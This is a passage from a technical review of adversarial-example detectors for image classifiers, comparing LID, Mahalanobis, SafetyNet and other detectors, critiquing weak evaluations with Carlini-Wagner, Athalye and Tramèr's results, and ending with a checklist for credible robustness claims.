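Both detectors do badly on transferred attacks. At 8/255, LID's detection rate falls from 94.4% to 2.8%, probably because an attack made on one network doesn't push another network's features nearly as far. The detector has learned a threshold between clean images and extreme ones, and the transferred images fall on the clean side. A lower threshold might recover some of them, but we can't tell without AUCs. SFAD's results fit the same explanation. It looks for low confidence, and on average it caught 65.5% of transferred attacks and 51.7% of direct ones.

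ImageNet results from Lorenz and colleagues show the same pattern. Ordinary LID had an AUC of 100% on BIM and PGD, higher than on any of Ma and colleagues' medical tasks. Its AUC was only 60.3% on DeepFool and 62.0% on the L2 version of CW, which both try to compute the smallest change that fools the network.

Neither medical study included a minimal attack. Ma and colleagues' version of CW runs for a fixed number of steps inside the L∞ budget, and Yao and colleagues used a large margin in theirs. The near-perfect detection scores on medical images may therefore depend as much on the choice of attack as on the images. Testing the same detectors on DeepFool attacks against the medical classifiers would be a simple way to check this.

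### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use LID and Mahalanobis as baselines for new methods, and their results vary widely. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tests several detectors on two CIFAR-10 networks under JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels. The next table shows detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate, with AUCs in brackets.

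| Detector | One CIFAR-10 network | Another CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 60.73% (93.81%) | 70.01% (92.57%) |
| Mahalanobis | 97.13% (98.78%) | 35.25% (92.18%) |
| NIC | 71.32% (93.56%) | 69.94% (93.04%) |
| Feature squeezing | 0.17% (63.96%) | 1.16% (71.87%) |
| Critical paths | 97.46% (99.15%) | 94.15% (98.42%) |

The Mahalanobis detector nearly matches the new method on the first network. On the second, it misses almost two attacks in three, although its AUC is less than 7 points lower. Testing on only one of these networks would give a misleading idea of how well the detector works.

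Yun and colleagues compared their layer-inconsistency detector with LID and three other baselines. On CIFAR-10, its combined score ranked first or second on FGSM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack. On ImageNet, it had the highest AUC on FGSM (97.60%) when the baselines had not been trained on that attack, but the strongest baselines beat it when they had. Its AUC on PGD was 99.99% in both cases. A detector that needs no adversarial images is therefore most attractive when the defender can't predict the attack.

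*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on medical images, the Mahalanobis distance was less accurate and had more false positives than a detector that adds noise to the image. This held for all three radiology networks tested. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, reported near-perfect scores for the Mahalanobis distance. The number of layers used may partly explain the difference. Yao and colleagues used every activation layer, while the 2026 comparison used three layers of the two convolutional networks and only the dense layer of the vision transformer, to save computation.

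A Mahalanobis detector can also score perfectly in a small trial and then fail on the test set. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) measured distances at five depths of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and combined them with logistic regression. In a pilot with 100 pictures each of four kinds (real, fake, compressed and adversarial), the detector's AUC was 100%. When refitted on the full data, it still had an AUC of 100% in cross-validation, but its detection rate on the test set was 0%. It also missed all 1,002 adversarial images made for the project.

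The average distance was 6.75 times larger after refitting. The paper attributes this to a broader covariance, but a broader covariance should make distances smaller. The pilot estimated its covariance from very few pictures, so the small-sample correction may have widened it, and the larger dataset would then have needed less correction. Five attempted fixes, including rescaling the features and refitting on test data, led to detection of at most 4.4% of the project's adversarial images. In a separate check, compressed real pictures also had more abnormal distances than adversarial ones, so a detector using distance alone would reject ordinary JPEG files first.

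Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) focus on the covariance estimate in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues uses ordinary averages and one covariance for all classes, so a few odd training pictures can distort its estimates. If five pictures have the values 1, 2, 2, 3 and 52 for one feature, the mean is 12, but without the last picture it is 2. Zhang and colleagues search for the subset of pictures whose features are most tightly clustered and estimate the mean and covariance from that subset alone. Keeping 75% of the pictures protects the estimate as long as no more than about a quarter are bad.

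They also give each class its own covariance, built from a shared part and a class-specific part, and use random projection to reduce the number of features and keep the matrices manageable. They report that the framework works on adversarial images, machine-written text, hallucinations and watermarks. A robust estimate protects the detector from bad training images, but an attacked image will still get a low distance if its features stay close to a class average.

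## Testing against an attacker who knows of the detector

A high AUC against attackers who don't know of the detector shows only that the detector works well on the images that standard attacks produce. It is weak evidence that altered images which fool both the classifier and the detector are hard to find.

Suppose 1,000 altered copies of a photograph all get the wrong label, and the detector flags 990 of them. An attacker who submits a copy at random has a 1% chance of getting through, but an attacker who can find one of the ten it misses gets through every time. This search is often easier than it sounds, because it adds one condition to an ordinary attack and even a small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values the attacker can adjust.

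### SafetyNet's own test

Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet against informed attackers on the same 3,200 SceneProof pairs they used for attackers unaware of the detector. They tried an attacker with full access to the classifier and detector, and several transfer attacks. The next table shows results for the full-access attack and, for each kind of substitute network, the more damaging of two transferred attacks. Each cell lists the results with no detector, with the continuous subnetwork and with SafetyNet on fc7.

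| Informed attack | Fake pairs that passed as real | Real pairs that passed as fake |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 32.8 / 26.3 / 16.3% | 55.3 / 21.9 / 3.7% |
| Transferred from a VGG19 | 20.0 / 17.1 / 17.2% | 3.1 / 0 / 0% |
| Transferred from a ResNet | 15.6 / 8.5 / 1.3% | 40.3 / 31.3 / 27.2% |

SafetyNet held up better than the subnetwork against an attacker with full access. With no attack on the detectors, 9.7% of fakes got past SafetyNet and 8.4% got past the subnetwork. The informed attacker raised these rates by 6.6 and 17.9 percentage points, respectively.

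The transferred attacks make the full-access figures hard to trust. The full-access attack made only 3.7% of real pairs fail, while one transferred from a ResNet made 27.2% fail. Adding two more SafetyNet detectors on other layers lowered the second figure only to 25%. An attacker with full access can also submit the transferred images, so full access should never do worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists a transferred attack outperforming a full-access one as a sign that the full-access attack has got stuck, rather than that the defence is strong.

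A likely cause is that the full-access attack targeted a smoothed copy of SafetyNet, because the real detector has almost no gradient for an attack to follow. Lu and colleagues concede that the copy can differ significantly from the original. The 16.3% and 3.7% are therefore best read as lower bounds on what an informed attacker can achieve.

The results may also contain a copying error. For the weaker ResNet attack, SafetyNet's figures are identical to those for an FGSM attack made without knowledge of the detector, although the other two systems' figures differ between the two attacks.

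### Is matching a code too hard?

Lu and colleagues also argue that SafetyNet is hard to attack in principle. An attacker could pick a code that the detector accepts and search for a mislabelled picture that produces it. The paper's bump construction shows that the suitable pictures can form separate islands. For example, a unit with a single input might respond with two bumps, centred at 0 and 1, each with a half-width of 0.4. The unit can then be on only near 0 or near 1. A search that starts near 0 and moves in small steps while keeping the unit on cannot reach the island near 1. Lu and colleagues conclude that the attacker's search is intractable.

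That conclusion doesn't follow. Separate islands remove the guarantee that small steps will find the best answer, but they don't make every answer hard to find. In the example, trying x = 0 solves the problem at once. People also routinely train neural networks and attack undefended ones without that guarantee.

The construction also describes the worst case, and Lu and colleagues don't show that trained networks resemble it. The attacker doesn't need to produce one particular code, because an RBF-SVM accepts many codes and a single mislabelled picture that produces any of them is enough.

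Rounding and a narrow kernel also protect SafetyNet by hiding its detector's gradient. Lu and colleagues themselves note that hiding gradients had failed to protect other networks, because an attacker can use the gradient of a similar network instead. Athalye and colleagues later examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

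One of the six, thermometer encoding, also relies on rounding. It replaces each pixel value with a string of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The paper introducing it reported that a CIFAR-10 classifier with this encoding and adversarial training kept 80% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues cut that to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The original results already showed a sign of this weakness, as transferred attacks had lowered accuracy to 67% while the full-access attack had left it at 80%. SafetyNet's results show the same pattern, but the comparison is only an analogy because thermometer encoding rounds the classifier's input, while SafetyNet rounds a copy of its activations.

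### Ten detectors under direct attack

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their papers had suggested even when the attacker was unaware of them. All ten failed against an informed attacker with full access.

Carlini and Wagner set no fixed budget. They measured how much larger the average change to an image had to be once a detector was in place:

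| Detector | Images | L2 change without detector | L2 change with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the picture | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| KD | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Subnetwork of Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

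On MNIST, evading KD or dropout uncertainty required changes large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the changes remained invisible for every detector, even dropout uncertainty, which required changes five times as large.

KD failed on CIFAR-10 even against an attacker unaware of the detector. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density than the clean original. Feinman and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with CW on their own CIFAR-10 network. The two teams used different networks and ran the attack differently, so a density score that works in one setup may be higher for adversarial images than for clean ones in another.

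A failed attack can make a detector seem more robust than it is, as happened with dropout uncertainty. This detector caught 95% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images when the attacker did not know about it, and it still caught 60% of those from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed to evade it. They then worked out why the attack's search was failing and reformulated it, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

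Their work on principal components shows why a real statistical difference between clean and adversarial images may offer no security. Principal components are the directions in which a set of images varies, ordered from most variation to least. One detector looked for unusual values in the last components. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of clean digits are almost always zero and standard attacks change them slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. The difference also disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

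Keeping the detector's details secret didn't help much either. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, succeeded against KD on MNIST with changes no larger than those needed with full access.

### LID and the medical detectors

Ma, Li and colleagues reported that their informed attack on LID never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues explain that the attack got stuck. LID depends on a picture's nearest neighbours, which change as the attack alters the picture, so a step that looks helpful for the current neighbours may not help with the next ones. The attack also had no limit on how far it could change a picture. Some change always works under those conditions, so a success rate of zero indicated that the attack was faulty.

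Athalye and colleagues then showed that an attacker can evade LID without knowing about it. They used ordinary attacks that push images far into the wrong class, within a budget of about 4/255. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and LID accepted 97% of the attacked images, compared with 98% of clean ones. The LID detectors had been trained on other attacks, CW and FGSM, which probably explains part of the failure. Ma, Li and colleagues told Athalye's group that they hadn't meant LID as a defence, but later papers have often used it as one.

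Yao and colleagues tested an attack on medical images that keeps an image's features close to those of normal images. Even though the attacker did not know which detector was in use, the attack lowered most AUCs for KD, LID, Mahalanobis and learned detectors from nearly 100% to below 80%.

None of these studies tested SafetyNet's quantised detector. Yao and colleagues attacked an RBF-SVM, but it apparently used unquantised features. The results above come from SafetyNet's inventors, though independent researchers may have tested the detector against an informed attacker elsewhere.

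### What a strong claim implies

A reader can check some claims of robustness without running an attack. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large. If that classifier would be far more robust than any known one, the claim about the detector is probably wrong.

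The proof treats the base classifier and detector as one system, which either labels a picture or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε on a clean picture *x* if it labels *x* correctly and gives every picture within ε of *x* either the correct label or a rejection. The new classifier, which never rejects anything, works as follows:

1. Run the system on the incoming picture. If it gives a label, return that label.
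2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 of that picture for one that the system accepts, and return its label.

Suppose an attacker has moved *x* by at most ε/2. If the system labels the attacked picture at step 1, the label is correct, because the picture is within ε of *x*. If the system rejects the picture, the search at step 2 always finds a picture the system accepts, because *x* itself is accepted and within range. The search may find a picture other than *x*, but that picture is at most ε/2 from the attacked one and therefore within ε of *x*, so its label must be correct.

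A number line shows why the distance halves. A clean picture of a cat is at 0. The system answers "cat" up to 2, rejects everything between 2 and 9, and answers "dog" from 9 onwards, so it is robust at ε = 8. If the attacker moves the picture to 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8 and can find only "cat". If the attacker moves it to 5, the classifier searches from 1 to 9 and may return "dog".

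The new classifier is too slow to use. With a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to nine levels, so the classifier may have to check about 10^2,931 pictures. But it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power, so record robustness would be surprising even in a classifier this slow. This part of the argument is a judgement rather than a theorem, because nobody has shown that unlimited computing power couldn't help.

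Applying the result requires the share of pictures on which the system is robust. Tramèr estimates the minimum share by subtracting from 100% the classifier's error rate on clean pictures, the detector's false-positive rate and the share of attacks it misses. An AUC alone isn't enough for this calculation. The claimed rates for one 2021 detector on CIFAR-10, at an L2 distance of 4, were 5%, 20% and 19%, so the system would be robust on at least 56% of pictures. The result would then imply a classifier with at least 56% accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best one Tramèr knew of achieved 10%.

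Tramèr applied the test to 14 detectors, including several that appear earlier in this comparison:

| Detector | Images and claimed distance | Robust accuracy implied at half the distance | Best known classifier there |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| KD with uncertainty | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
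| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Twelve of the 14 papers Tramèr examined reported detection results that implied a classifier more robust than the state of the art. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as claims about all attacks. This is a harsh reading of papers that claimed less, but a buyer would probably read them the same way.

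The last column is out of date, but the Mahalanobis result would still be remarkable today. It implies at least 81% accuracy at 10/255, while the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 list reaches 75.28% at the easier budget of 8/255.

The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at ε. Letting a system reject inputs can therefore roughly double the perturbation size it withstands. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match this. Tramèr cites a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and a detector with 37% at 8/255.

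A claim modest enough to pass the test can still be false. The proof also requires a proper distance between images, so it doesn't apply to adversarial patches measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover.

### Results from 2026

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed a separate attack at each of several detectors, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The next table gives AUCs and, in brackets, the share of successful attacks that the detector accepted.

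| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 3.0% (98.0%) | 8.3% (98.6%) | 37.0% (100%) |
| Mahalanobis, ignoring correlations | 0.6% (100%) | 16.2% (97.0%) | 11.8% (99.7%) |
| Highest class probability | 2.7% (99.4%) | 9.1% (97.2%) | 1.6% (99.9%) |
| Their verifier network | 79.1% (57.2%) | 80.8% (56.9%) | 79.9% (51.3%) |

Logistic regression on activations is the most similar of these methods to DFeat, and it fails almost completely. Its AUC on STL-10 is less poor than the others, but it accepted every adversarial image.

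The verifier does far better, but it is the only detector in the table trained on attacks aimed at itself. Without that training, it accepted 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10, so the training accounts for nearly all of its advantage. Vashagh and Razavi-Far didn't train the simpler detectors this way, so the table can't show whether a second network is the better design.

Even with the training, the verifier accepted 95.6% of images attacked under an L2 limit on CIFAR-10, 94.5% on SVHN and 37.6% on STL-10. The limit of 3.0 was generous for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.7. STL-10 images are larger, and at their full size of 96 × 96 pixels the same change gives 5.2. The limit may therefore have been tighter relative to image size on STL-10, which could explain why the verifier accepted fewer attacked images there.

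On CIFAR-10, the base classifier mislabels 7.0% of clean pictures, the verifier wrongly rejects 5.6%, and 57.2% of attacks get through. By Tramèr's calculation, the whole system is therefore robust on at least 30% of pictures at 8/255, and on not much more than 40%. This is believable but far below the 75.28% that the best robust classifier achieves at the same perturbation limit without a detector, though that classifier is probably much larger than the ResNet-18 used here.

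*GraphRectify*, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, reports scores against informed attacks that look much better, with average AUCs of 87.7% for the transferred detector and 84.0% for one trained from scratch. Neither detector had trained on attacks aimed at itself. In *Learning to Verify*, the detectors without such training scored about 3% or less on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. The most likely explanation for the difference is that *GraphRectify* used weaker attacks.

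The results for individual attacks support the same conclusion. The transferred detector had an AUC of 83.6% under one-step FGSM, 87.4% under PGD and 91.2% under a longer attack modelled on part of AutoAttack. More steps should make an attack stronger, but here the detector did better against attacks with more steps, a pattern that Athalye and colleagues list as another warning sign. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the AUCs may include pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly, and FGSM usually leaves more of those. The detector's lead over training from scratch may be real under these attacks, but 87.7% is a poor guide to how it would do under stronger ones.

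### What a credible evaluation includes

The following checks can help in judging a claim of robustness. Most come from Carlini and Wagner's survey and from Athalye and colleagues.

- The paper states what the attacker knows and how far a picture may change. It doesn't rely on the attacker being ignorant of the design or short of computing time.
- The researchers aim a strong, many-step attack at the finished detector, and repeat the test if they change the detector afterwards.
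- They report how many attacked pictures fool the classifier *and* pass the detector. A high detection rate means little if the attack rarely changes the label.
- The attack behaves sensibly. Many steps beat one step, full access beats transferred images, larger budgets give more successes, and an unlimited budget gives 100%. Random guessing doesn't find adversarial images that the attack missed.
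- The researchers try several attacks and count a picture as safe only if all of them fail on it. If one attack succeeds on half the pictures and another on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but no picture is safe.
- They report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or lower, as well as the AUC.
- The tests go beyond MNIST and cover more than one way of measuring the change to a picture.
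- The classifier that the claim implies at half the distance is no better than the best current one, or the paper acknowledges that it would be a breakthrough and defends it as such.
- The code is public. Seven of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked had none, so they had to rebuild those before testing them.
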